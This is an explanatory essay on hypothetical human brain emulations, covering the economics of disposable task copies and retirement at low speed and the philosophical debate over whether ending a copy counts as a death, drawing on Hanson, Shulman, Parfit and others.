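# Disposable task copies, copy-clan loyalty and superorganisms of brain emulations

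## What a brain emulation is and what copying one would allow

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, with the same memories, skills and temperament. Nobody has made one of a human being. Economists and philosophers write about the idea because an emulation would be both a worker and a file, and whoever held the file could copy it, store it, restart it from any saved point or erase it.

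A small literature, effectively dating from 1994, covers the possible consequences of copying emulations. Its questions are whether a copy made for an hour's work and then erased would have reason to object, which sorts of people would supply most of the copies, and whether a large group of copies of one person might come to act almost as a single organism, as an ant colony does. The arguments are conditional because there are no emulated humans to run experiments on. They draw on economics, the philosophy of personal identity, game theory and biology.

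*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation can use any means. The survey's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. This difference matters for the arguments in later sections, which concern copies in situations that the original person never met. How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Neurons and their connections are surely needed, but the role of glial cells (the brain's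 non-neuronal cells), hormones and many signalling molecules is unclear.

Brain emulation has so far reached the fruit fly, and only partly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate, with a model of about 140,000 neurons steering a simulated body. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledges that the neurons are simplified, learning is largely missing, separate controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the body, and the team chose by hand how strongly each brain signal affected it. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), examined the neuron model behind the demonstration and found that only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the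 brain map. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. For humans the measurements barely exist. Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the resolution of single synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons in it, out of some 16,000. A review led from the University of Warwick, which The Brighter Side of News describes in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, concludes that measuring one living person's brain is harder than finding the computing power. Stanford plans to collect data for five years and train a "digital twin" of the human brain on them, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that this would be useful or feasible. The Allen Institute, in *How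 far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts human emulation a few decades away.

### The main texts

The discussion starts with *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay by Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University. "Upload" was then the usual word for an emulation. Hanson supposes that people learn to model small pieces of brain before they learn to write intelligent software. He compares emulating a brain to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in. He concludes that once emulated minds can copy themselves, wages fall, and people who value life even when it is hard and short come to make up most of the population.

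Ten years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), explored scenarios in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates what people care about. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), reads Bostrom's warning as covering happiness, humour and conscious experience. He argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he accepted the prospect of somewhat larger organisations but disputed the rest.

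The longest treatment is Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses "em" as short for an emulation. It applies standard economics, physics and social science to a single scenario. Hanson chose the scenario's parameters because they seemed most likely or kept the analysis simple, so the book's many numbers are one author's estimates and depend on his starting assumptions.

### Saving, copying and changing speed

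The condition of an emulation at a given moment (every connection strength and current level of activity) is held in a computer's memory as numbers. Writing those numbers to storage produces a saved state. Loading them into a second machine while the first keeps running produces a copy. The two minds are identical at that instant, then diverge as their experiences differ. Loading an old saved state restarts the person as she was when the state was taken, with no memory of anything since. An operator pauses an emulation by ceasing to update the numbers, and when updating resumes, her next thought follows the last one without a gap. The literature sometimes does not distinguish between erasing a running copy, which loses whatever that copy has experienced since the last save, and also erasing the last remaining saved state, which loses the person.

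The files would be large. Hanson's 1994 essay assumed 10^15 bits of fast memory for one mind, which is 125 terabytes. More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues put fairly simple models of mouse neurons at 15 to 30 kilobytes each. At that size, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, ten to twenty times Hanson's number. Hanson nonetheless estimates in his book that an emulation could afford to archive herself at least every five minutes of her own time.

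An emulation runs faster if more hardware works on it in parallel. Hanson estimates that the cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. Doubling the speed doubles the cost of each clock hour but also doubles the experience the emulation gets in that hour, so an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed in this range. At a thousand times human speed, an eight-hour working day takes 29 seconds. At a thousandth of human speed, one hour of experience takes about six weeks. At a millionth, the emulation experiences a calendar year as about half a minute, and running it for that year costs very little. This is why Hanson can imagine worn-out copies retiring at very low speed instead of ending.

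Very fast minds have other disadvantages. The outside world and their computers seem slow to them. Signals also take time to travel, so by Hanson's calculation, two emulations running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

### A contract lawyer's Tuesday

Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer. This section uses a fictional one named Judith, who was 46 when technicians scanned her. She now works in a virtual office on rented hardware that costs $5 for each hour she experiences, and clients pay $100 for that hour.

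At nine on Tuesday, Judith has slept well and just read the file on a shipping company, and the system saves her state. Three jobs arrive within a few minutes, so her firm starts three copies from that state while the original continues working on a brief due on Wednesday. Each copy remembers the same breakfast and believes she is the Judith who has just sat down at her desk. Asking the four about their past or opinions would not show which is the original.

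The first is a task copy, made for a single short job. She reviews a lease at ordinary speed, writes a memo in two hours and stops. The second has a client waiting on the telephone, so the firm runs her at a thousand times human speed. She spends four hours of her own time on a supply agreement while the client waits about 14 seconds, and the hardware bill is $20, the same as at ordinary speed. The third is to negotiate a licence, but the other side has not sent its schedules. The firm pauses her at half past nine and resumes her when the schedules come at four in the afternoon. She finishes the sentence she had begun, unaware of the gap until she notices the clock.

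By evening the original has a memo and a marked-up agreement on her desk that she does not remember writing. The third copy has learned how the opposing counsel bluffs, which will be useful next month. The firm can keep this copy on as a second lawyer or have her write notes before she ends, but it cannot give the original the copy's memories of the afternoon. The nine o'clock state also stays in the archive, so the firm could start another Judith from it on Friday, or in ten years, and she would believe it was Tuesday morning. A saved state used this way is called a template. All the copies that descend from one scanned human form a copy-clan, however much they have come to differ.

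A stolen state would be just as usable. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves, so he expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security.

### Why wages would fall towards running costs

Suppose an hour of work by Judith, an emulated contract lawyer, sells for $100 and costs $5 to produce. An investor can lend each new copy the price of her hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still live well. Hanson argues that Judith need not want more copies of herself, as long as she has no objection and thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the fee drops until it covers only running costs plus whatever margin the least demanding competent lawyer insists on. If Judith will not work for less than $30 and a rival clan will accept $6, the rival's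 copies take the work, and most contract lawyers are soon copies of one person. A few willing clans are enough to cause this, provided they cannot collude to keep fees up. Shulman adds that the growing number of copies also compete for computers, so rents rise as wages fall. Wages end up at subsistence level, just covering hardware, energy and other running costs. Hanson's book estimates that once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages will lie within about a factor of four of that cost. Poverty of this kind need not involve hunger or pain, since virtual food and comfort are cheap. But it leaves little slack, so a clan that wastes a few per cent of its computing time cannot pay its rent, and the later arguments about selection depend on this. Hanson concedes that laws limiting copying could stop the process,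 but doubts that governments could enforce them worldwide.

### What the arguments take for granted

Hanson thinks brain emulation can work because ordinary physics is local and finite and brains tolerate small disturbances, so a good enough model of each small part should exist, even if it is hard to find. Neither his argument nor Shulman's depends on the copies being conscious. Shulman sets the question aside, and Hanson observes that an emulation would act as if it felt things and that many people would believe it did. Both arguments do require emulations to behave competently for hours or years, and the fly models are a long way short of that. Such competence requires learning, because an emulation that could not learn would not remember what it did that morning.

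Hanson also assumes that nobody can redesign an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. In his view, people would find it easier to copy a brain than to design a mind because they don't understand minds well enough, and for the same reason they couldn't improve the copy much. Shulman allows for more change. He imagines researchers trying software equivalents of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes on large numbers of copies, and expects most attempts to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to succeed. Bostrom's scenarios depart furthest from human minds, since they include a population that has lost conscious experience. Hanson's stricter assumption matters for what follows because if engineers could write loyalty into Judith, nobody would have to search for people who already had it.

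Hanson also forecasts that other artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which would make emulated labour worth buying. Human emulation may be decades away, so every rival technology would have to fall short for decades. If the forecast is wrong, the wage argument for emulations fails. The reasoning about copies and loyalty depends less on this forecast. In a seminar abstract, Shulman applied that reasoning to intelligent programs in general, whether or not they began as brains.

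The remaining assumption is that separate copies cannot merge back into one mind. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the ability to merge copies would end the upload era, and he repeated in his reply to Shulman that there may be no easy way to combine copies that have adapted to different tasks. Two copies start with the same connection strengths, and each changes them in its own way. Adding both sets of changes to the original might not produce a mind with both sets of memories, or a sane one. Shulman's proposal for training emulations has the same limit, since it involves testing thousands of copies, making the best performer the next template and deleting the others. Whatever Judith's third copy learned on Tuesday afternoon stays with that copy unless she writes it down, or unless the firm makes her the new template and gives up the copy that spent the afternoon on the brief.

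## How a copy made for a single task works, and when it pays

Hanson expects task copies, like the one who reviewed Judith's lease, to do most of the work in an economy of emulations. He calls them "spurs". His case is largely about money and depends on four quantities: how much of a worker's hardware bill is spent on rest, how much better she works when fresh, how long it takes to tell her what to do, and how much she would have learned if she had carried on.

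### From saved state to memo

The firm first chooses a saved state to copy. For the lease it wants Judith's nine o'clock state, because a copy from Monday evening would be tired and would not have seen the client's file. The best state need not be recent, and for a routine lease it might be months old.

Once the firm has started the copy, someone has to tell her that she is the copy before explaining the job. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines this briefing as a video call between two versions of one person. The copy is dismayed, because she wanted help with a report and never expected to be the one providing it. The original offers her a good dinner once the work is done, after which she will go to sleep and the original will carry on the life they share. When the copy resists, the original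 offers her retirement at a slower speed among other retired people. Finally, the original offers to let her stay at normal speed permanently, as something like an identical twin, on condition that neither of them ever makes a temporary copy again.

The sketch is fiction, and Karnofsky deliberately made his character inattentive so that she would face the question late. He expects most people to rehearse the conversation mentally before they sign up. Still, both minds remember agreeing, so a firm should find out whether a person can accept being the copy before it copies her. If she can't, the firm ends up with a permanent second employee it had not planned to pay for.

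After the briefing, the copy does the work and hands over a written result, which the original has to spend time reading. The copy then ends or retires, usually before the end of the day in Hanson's scenario. Many real people might refuse such terms. A review of Hanson's book on the computer science blog Computational Complexity objected that emulations of human beings may not want a short working life and a long retirement, even if the arrangement makes economic sense. Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying more on culture than on rationality, because a culture can press its members to find ways to accept what it needs from them. The costs below are the same whether or not a copy who accepts is consenting to her own death.

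### What the firm saves

The first saving comes from not paying for rest. A continuing worker has to sleep, because the software reproduces the brain's need for sleep, and the firm rents her hardware all night. Running her faster at night would get her back to work sooner but would not cut the bill, since an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed. Hanson guesses that emulations would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. A task copy starts rested and stops before she needs to sleep, so one night's sleep by the template serves every copy made from it.

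The reviewer at Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and needs to remember nothing from one day to the next. The hospital lets her sleep once and saves her state in the morning. When she tires, she finishes her current operation, and the hospital ends that copy and starts the rested surgeon again for the next patient. Holidays could work the same way. One template could spend every day on holiday while a thousand copies of her worked, each remembering a life of almost constant leisure, and 99.9% of the firm's emulations would be at work at any moment. The reviewer's thousand copies work for 24 hours at a stretch, which would lose the benefit of replacing tired copies with rested ones.

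Shulman proposed the second saving. People work much better at some times than at others, so a firm that regularly takes snapshots of a worker can start every copy from the one taken when she was at her best. If a job would outlast that peak because it requires a lot of reading, the worker would do the reading first. The firm would then take a new snapshot and start copies from it for the separate parts of the job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour.

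He cites three studies of fatigue in support: Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) on lost sleep, Henning and colleagues (1997) on frequent short breaks for people who work at computers, and Barger and colleagues (2006) on medical errors and extended hospital shifts. These studies concern how far performance drops when people are tired or work without a pause, but Shulman's claim depends on the gap between a well-rested person's average hour and her best one. Hanson's figures, quoted by Slate Star Codex, are that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest. On those figures, a fresh copy who works for an hour finishes 6% below her starting level and averages 3% below it. That is a reason to break work into pieces of about an hour, as Hanson argues, but most of the supposed peak would have to come from something else, such as good and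 bad days, distraction, or boredom with repetitive work.

Hanson puts the total saving from task copies at "a factor of two or three". The following example is an illustration, not his own derivation. Suppose Judith's hardware costs $5 for each hour she experiences. If she works 12 hours out of 24, the firm pays for two hours of hardware per working hour, or $10. A copy who works for one hour after a six-minute briefing uses 1.1 hours of hardware, or $5.50. Suppose also that the copy does 25% more in that hour because she starts from Judith's peak, which is a guess. The firm then pays $4.40 for as much work as the continuing Judith does in an hour, a saving of a factor of about 2.3.

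| Who does the work | Cost of one ordinary hour's output | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing worker, 12 hours' work in 24 | $10.00 | 1.0 |
| One-hour copy, six-minute briefing | $5.50 | 1.8 |
| The same, with 25% more output at peak | $4.40 | 2.3 |
| The same, and the original spends six minutes reading the result | $5.20 | 1.9 |
| Ten-minute copy, with the same briefing, peak and reading | $11.20 | 0.9 |

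Most of the gain comes from skipping sleep and leisure, and a smaller part comes from working at peak productivity. Shulman already counts sleep in his gap between peak and average, so multiplying his "severalfold" by Hanson's factor would count it twice. To reach a threefold saving in the third row, Judith would have to produce 65% more at her peak than on average, and a fourfold saving would require 120% more. The idea is limited by the overheads of briefing and reading, which hardly shrink with the job, so a ten-minute task costs more to give to a copy than for Judith to do herself (last row).

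The table omits the time it takes to load a mind. Based on the neuron sizes that Zanichelli and colleagues give, a saved state might take up 1.3 petabytes or more, which would take about 22 minutes to load at a terabyte a second. If the hardware stood idle during loading, each copy would cost the firm about $1.80 more. Copies from one template might avoid much of this loading by sharing the parts of the file that none of them had changed, but nobody knows how much of a working brain stays unchanged for an hour.

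### What the copy would have learned

Whatever a task copy learns is lost when the copy ends, which Hanson identifies as the drawback of using one. For a single worker, we can estimate roughly when this loss outweighs the saving. In the fourth row, sending a copy saves the firm $4.80 per hour of ordinary work. Judith's own working time costs $10 an hour, so $4.80 buys about 29 minutes of it. If doing an hour of the work herself would save her more than 29 minutes of later work, through greater speed or fewer mistakes, she should do it herself. Otherwise the firm should send a copy.

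The same rule applies to small improvements spread over a long time. If an hour on a new kind of contract makes Judith 0.1% faster at all similar work, the hour becomes worthwhile after 480 more hours of that work, or 40 of her working days. Her first lease probably teaches her more than enough to justify doing it herself, but her three-hundredth probably does not. Notes reduce what is lost when a copy does the work. The copy can write down that a particular opposing counsel bluffs on the second day, but judgement and knack are harder to record.

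Task copies suit work that is self-contained, quick to explain and that the original has long mastered, such as drafting a standard lease, performing an operation that has no bearing on the next, searching old cases, giving a second opinion or making one phone call. Continuing workers keep work that builds from day to day, such as running a team, negotiating with the same person for months, or doing research in which every result changes the next question. They also keep small tasks that take longer to explain than to do.

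The rule changes when the worker is a template, because every later copy inherits what she learns. The firm forgoes $4.80 by letting her do the job, but at $5.20 an hour it recovers that once her later copies together save about 55 minutes. With a thousand later copies, each has to save only 3.3 seconds. Hanson argues more generally that training gets cheaper when one emulation trains and many copies use the training. A sensible firm would therefore give its template the instructive jobs and leave the rest to copies.

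Shulman's snapshot method for long jobs is a mixture of the two. If a lawsuit takes 10 hours of reading and 40 hours of separate pieces of drafting, Judith alone would cost $500. If she does the reading and the firm then takes a snapshot and gives the drafting to copies, the bill is $100 plus about $208. The copies may finish drafting within an hour or so if no piece depends on another, though Judith will need several hours to read the drafts. The ratio is about 1.6, lower than for a single short task, because Judith does the reading at the full rate.

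### Paying for retirement

A firm may have to offer its copies retirement, because the law requires it or because people like Karnofsky's reluctant copy will not work otherwise. To run a retired copy indefinitely on investment income, the firm needs capital equal to her yearly running cost divided by the yearly rate of return. Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulation who costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed she costs ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns in a bond paying 1%. She can keep running as long as the bond pays, experiencing about a week every twenty years.

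Hanson's numbers are far more extreme. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that the economy of emulations would double roughly every month and that the typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed. Suppose investments grow as fast as the economy, so that capital earns about 69% a month, compounded continuously. If a copy works at that typical speed for one hour of her own time, at a cost of $5, then running her at the same speed for a full month would cost $3.65 million. Retiring her at a millionth of that speed would cost $3.65 a month. An investment of about $5.30 ($3.65 divided by 0.69) would pay for that forever, so her retirement would cost about as much as her hour of work.

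The match depends on her working speed. A copy who works at ordinary human speed and retires to a millionth of it needs only half a cent for retirement, a thousandth of what her hour of work cost. The match depends even more on the growth rate. If the economy doubled every 15 years, as Hanson says it does now, the fast copy's retirement would cost about $950. A contributor to the economics site Econlib (2016) called monthly doubling an extraordinary claim and said Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence it requires. Hanson based the estimate on how long factories take to reproduce their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. If growth is much slower than that, the fast copy's retirement is no longer cheap.

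Even at Hanson's growth rate, retirement adds $5.30 to a job that costs $5.50, so the one-hour copy in the table's fourth row saves the firm only about 6% over having the original do the work. Slowing her to a ten-millionth of her working speed cuts the cost of retirement to 53 cents and brings the saving ratio back to 1.8. Retirement takes the same capital however briefly a copy worked, so for one who works for five minutes, one of the very short working lives that the Computational Complexity review mentions, the $5.30 would be more than twelve times the cost of her labour. Firms that promised retirement to everyone would have a strong reason to make tasks longer or retirement slower.

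Below some speed, slowing an emulation further saves little money. Katja Grace's *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015) explains Hanson's reasoning. An emulation running half as fast needs half as much computing but just as much memory, because the whole brain must still be stored. Once memory costs more than computing, going slower saves little. Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. If the limit is as high as a millionth, memory doubles the cost of the half-cent retirement to a cent, which is still negligible. At today's growth rate the same retirement would cost about $1.90, a large share of an hour's wages for an emulation on subsistence pay. Grace points out that at Hanson's middle estimate, someone who had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced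 about a year, and a thousand years of calendar time would pass almost instantly.

Retirement "for ever" may therefore feel short. The copy who retires for $5.30 runs at a thousandth of human speed, so she experiences under nine hours per calendar year. Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, which would give her perhaps 9 to 18 hours by then. If growth then fell back to present rates, her capital would pay for about 1/180 of her original speed.

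An emulation who retires to a slower speed may not live out her retirement. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), estimated the danger to ordinary humans living beside emulations that experience millennia in a single human year. If each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered less reassurance than Caplan thought, and that he could say little about what happens after the emulation era. Slow retirees face the same danger as Caplan's humans, although they have working copies of themselves among the fast emulations. The Slate Star Codex reviewer expects a war to destroy the data centre within a couple of minutes of the retiree's own time. He also describes a harsher pension scheme, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and, at retirement, one chosen at random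 survives and the rest are ended. The survivor gets thousands of times what she could have saved alone.

### Work that depends on forgetting

Task copies are useful for some jobs because their memories are lost. A human auditor who reads a company's private files can promise to keep quiet, but she will still remember them, and they may influence her work for the company's rivals even if she means to be fair. A task copy can read everything, hand over a list of irregularities and end. Hanson suggests the same arrangement for counselling and for the police, whose copies could search private records and report only the legal violations they found. For this to work, other people have to control what the copy passes on, because a copy who can write a free-form report can put anything into it.

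Hanson's "safe" is a sealed computer that holds two task copies, one from each side of a disagreement, and outputs only a single bit, a yes or a no. It lets one person show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know." Suppose Judith, an emulated lawyer, is fighting a lawsuit, and the opposing lawyer, also an emulation, claims to hold a confidential document that would make her settle at once. He cannot show it to her without giving the secret away, so each of them puts a copy into the safe. Her copy reads the document, asks his copy whatever she likes, and sends out "settle" or "don't settle". Both copies then end. Judith never learns what the document said, but she has the verdict of a copy that had her own judgement and loyalties when it was made an hour earlier. Hanson thinks rulers could use safes in the same way to reassure wary citizens.

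The reply is limited to a single bit because a longer message could reveal the secret. Even a one-bit reply leaks a little, and ten yes-or-no answers about the same secret are enough to pick out one possibility among 1,024. The timing of the reply could also leak information unless the safe always opens at a fixed moment.

Judith's copy also cannot leave the safe to check whether the document is a forgery. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that she rely mainly on evidence she can verify inside, so the builders would want to load public registers and other reference data before sealing the safe. One commenter worried that during her hour or two there, the copy experiences the original as someone bent on destroying whatever is unique to her, and may come to want things that the original does not. Others replied that this is no worse than losing two hours of memory, and that nobody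 who minded would volunteer. But the objection concerns the safe's reliability as well as its ethics, because a copy who resents her position still controls the one bit on which the original will act.

Secrecy also prevents a copy who has read the document from retiring among other copies at a slower speed. Even at a millionth of her old speed, she still knows what it says and could tell other retirees. The firm either ends her or keeps her running in a sealed environment, where she could perhaps talk to the other lawyer's copy but nobody else.

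## Whether ending a task copy is a death

Judith's task copy starts work at nine on a memo about a lease. At eleven she hands it in, and the firm stops her. The original Judith is still at her desk working on the brief, and the archive still holds the state the copy started from. The copy's two hours of thinking are gone for good, and the dispute is over whether a person was lost too. If software feels nothing, there was nobody to lose, so the parties to the dispute suppose that the copy has experiences, as she herself would insist.

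### The forgotten party

The best-known argument that nobody died is a comparison Hanson made in 1994 about a case slightly different from Judith's. He imagined an emulation who could make a copy as a gamble. The copy might earn a great deal, but would more probably fail, run out of money and face "eviction" from her hardware. Some people would decline the gamble because they would regard eviction as a death. Others would mind it hardly more than forgetting a party where they had been too drunk, since they would lose only their experiences since the copying. The comparison suits a task copy who has run for two hours much better than an evicted copy, who might have struggled on for months and would then have a good deal to forget.

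Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) recommends Hanson's later essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?* to readers who are still unconvinced. The reviewer writes that when a thousand other copies exist, going to sleep and not waking up feels like delegating back to a different version of oneself. He adds that it hardly matters whether this is true, because some emulations will think so and they will be the ones who volunteer for short jobs. That is a prediction about which emulations selection will favor, and it doesn't settle the moral question, because a population can be at ease with something that harms its members.

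Hanson explained the idea in terms of learning in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Fitch about Hanson's book. For humans, doing something and remembering it go together, and even a dull afternoon teaches something. An emulation can do something without remembering it, so she would keep the few experiences worth learning from and only a note about the rest. Described this way, the memo on the lease was an afternoon's work that Judith chose not to remember.

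Hanson's book also makes an economic argument. Erasing the last copy of a valuable program might be an enormous loss, while erasing an ordinary copy is a very small one, and Hanson thinks the same holds for a trained emulation and a copy of her made a few hours ago. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, quotes this argument and replies, "Really?" The doubt is fair, because the argument covers only the loss to whoever wanted the software, such as the firm. To argue that the copy herself loses very little, Hanson relies on his party analogy.

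But nearly everyone would agree that the drunk guest is the same man who wakes up with a headache, and at midnight he would have been glad to hear that he would be fine in the morning. A copy who hears at eleven that Judith will be fine in the morning might be pleased for Judith but object that this is not her own survival. Answering her requires a theory of what a person has reason to want when she wants to survive.

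### Parfit's cases

The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered such a theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that people have reason to want a relation he called R to hold between themselves and someone who exists tomorrow, though they think they want that someone to be the very same person as themselves. R consists of psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both. Shulman cites it as one basis on which emulations might accept deletion. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's breakfast or carrying out an intention formed last week, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty, and so on back. Parfit thought that any cause of these links would do, so a scanner could preserve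 R as well as a brain could.

Parfit's main argument for R is a case in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and each of the people who wake up has his memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say that the man had survived, so it would be odd to count a double success as his death. Yet he cannot be identical to both people, since they are not identical to each other, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that the man is neither of them but has lost nothing worth caring about, because R holds between him and each of them. Unlike identity, R can link one person to several. On this account Judith has no cause for alarm at one minute to nine, when she is about to become four people.

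The division case concerns someone looking ahead before a split, but at one minute to eleven the task copy has already split off and is about to stop. Her situation is much closer to Parfit's Branch-Line Case, in which a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars. The machine leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live. He talks to the replica, who promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Most readers feel that the man on Earth is going to die. Parfit held that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because the two lives overlap for only a few days, which is too short to matter much.

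To support this he described a sleeping pill he had taken. It left him awake for about an hour and then wiped out his memory of the second half of that hour. During that half-hour he was on a psychological branch line, because he remembered his past but nobody in the future would remember what he was then thinking. Few people would be terrified by such a pill. If he solved a practical problem during the half-hour, he had to write himself a letter about it, as though to another person, and he once found such a letter under his razor. Task copies who write notes for the original are doing the same thing.

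| Case | Who carries on | Overlap between the two | Same brain or running process carries on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten party | The guest | None | Yes |
| Sleeping pill | The person who took it | None | Yes |
| Tired surgeon, ended and restarted from the morning's saved state | A fresh copy of her | None | No |
| Branch-Line Case | The replica on Mars | A few days | No |
| Judith's task copy | The original Judith | Two hours | No |

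The Branch-Line Case fits Judith's copy best, with the roles reversed. In Parfit's story the person who dies has the old body, the marriage and the house, but here the newcomer dies. This should not matter to anyone who thinks only R matters, because the copy remembers the marriage and the house just as well. Shulman's version of the party comparison, in which a copy made the night before replaces a deleted emulation, is the surgeon's case. It is somewhat easier to accept because nobody has to watch someone else carry on with her life.

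Parfit also considered an old man about to die who will be outlived by a replica made forty years earlier. Because the replica has had forty years of his own, Parfit agreed that this is much worse than ordinary survival, though better than ordinary death. It would be about as good as survival if the replica were continuous with the man as he was ten days or ten minutes ago. So on Parfit's account, ending a copy gets gradually worse the longer she has worked, with no point at which it becomes a death. Judith, at 46, has lived about 400,000 hours, and her task copy shares all but two of them with the woman who carries on. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most emulations would be copies lasting only a few hours, so ending them would be among the least bad cases on Parfit's account. Ending Hanson's evicted entrepreneur of 1994 would be worse.

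The weak point is the step from the pill to the branch line. Someone may take the pill calmly because nearly all of her psychology will be there in the morning, or because the same brain will wake up. Both are true of the pill, so we can't infer from her calm which one she is relying on. When a task copy is ended, nearly all of its psychology continues, but the same brain doesn't wake up. The party and the pill will therefore reassure people who already think that psychology is what matters, but it isn't obvious why they should reassure anyone else.

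### Who stops at eleven

It seems better to say that the copy and the original in the story are two streams of experience in two places, and that the ending of either is the end of somebody, however alike they are, than to argue from how far they have diverged. A common reaction to the story is that the copy became a new person as soon as her morning began to differ from the original's. If so, a person died at eleven after living for two hours, with memories of somebody else's childhood. But it is hard to say how much difference is needed. Two emulations started from one state and given exactly the same inputs would think exactly the same thoughts, so by this test they would be one person until the telephone rang in one of the offices. The test looks arbitrary if a ringing telephone is enough to make a new person, and if more is needed, two hours on a lease may not be enough.

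Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), proposed that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely, provided that the continuer is close enough and has no equal rival. Whether the copy is Judith then depends on what counts as close. If only psychology counts, the copies and the original tie at nine o'clock, and Judith does not survive as any of them. If an unbroken running process also counts, the original is the closest continuer and the copy is someone else. But if the original's hardware fails at ten o'clock and the saved state is lost with it, the copy is now the closest continuer, so she would become Judith even though nothing had happened to her. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that a person's identity could depend on an accident in another building.

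Other theories tie identity to the body. Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) defends the view that each of us is a biological organism that lasts as long as its life processes do and cannot be moved elsewhere by transferring memories. On that view, no emulation was ever the woman whom technicians scanned at 46. The view is less useful for deciding whether one emulation is the same person as another, because neither is an organism, so something has to stand in for the body. Hardware is a poor candidate, because an operator can move a running emulation to another machine, and she would then die with each move. A more plausible substitute is the running process, the unbroken sequence in which each state of the emulated brain produces the next. The copy's process stops at eleven and no later state follows from it, so by that standard she dies, while the drunk guest and the man with the pill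 do not.

### What the copy has to lose

One can argue for the copy without settling any of this. At one minute to eleven, she has plans, wants to know how the negotiation turns out, and could have the next hour if the firm left her running. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), holds that how much someone loses by dying depends on the good she would otherwise have had, discounted by how weakly her present self is tied to the self who would have had it. The copy is as closely tied to her own afternoon as any of us is to ours, so her stake is large. A defender of the forgetting view will say that she gets her afternoon anyway, through the original. But the original won't do what the copy was about to do, or remember having wanted to do it.

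A copy who earns subsistence pay gets another hour only if somebody spends about $5 on it, and she would not have existed without the job. Two comfortable hours of interesting work probably pass Hanson's test for agreeing to a copy, which is that her life would be worth living. But that test is too weak to justify ending her. Gregory Kavka showed this in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) with the example of a couple who take money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life may be worth living, and the child would not have existed without the deal, yet the couple has plainly done wrong. An employer who makes a copy in order to stop her after two hours likewise needs a better defence than that her two hours were worth living.

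Even a successful defence of ending a copy would not justify mistreating it while it runs. In another of Parfit's cases, a hospital operates without anaesthetic and then gives patients a drug to make them forget. A patient who wakes up unable to remember whether his operation is over will hope that it is, even though an operation he has forgotten still hurt him. In the same way, a client who torments Judith's copy from nine until eleven has tormented someone, and erasing the copy does not undo it. Hanson's fear of pirates who enslave stolen copies makes sense only if what happens to a copy matters while it is happening.

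On Econlib in 2016, Bryan Caplan accused Hanson of adopting a philosophy of mind while claiming to avoid one, because the book treats emulations as fully human and even calls them our descendants. If emulations are as human as the book's readers, so are task copies. Hanson can then hold both that emulations are people and that ending most of them is a small matter only if the forgetting view is true, and not just something emulations would believe.

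### Consent given at nine o'clock

Judith agreed to all this before the copying, and the copy remembers agreeing. How much that settles depends on whether the copy is the same person as the Judith who agreed. If she is, the consent is her own, but then Judith is still alive at noon and there was hardly a death to consent to. If she is a different person, she is certainly about to die, and the firm has only someone else's consent to it.

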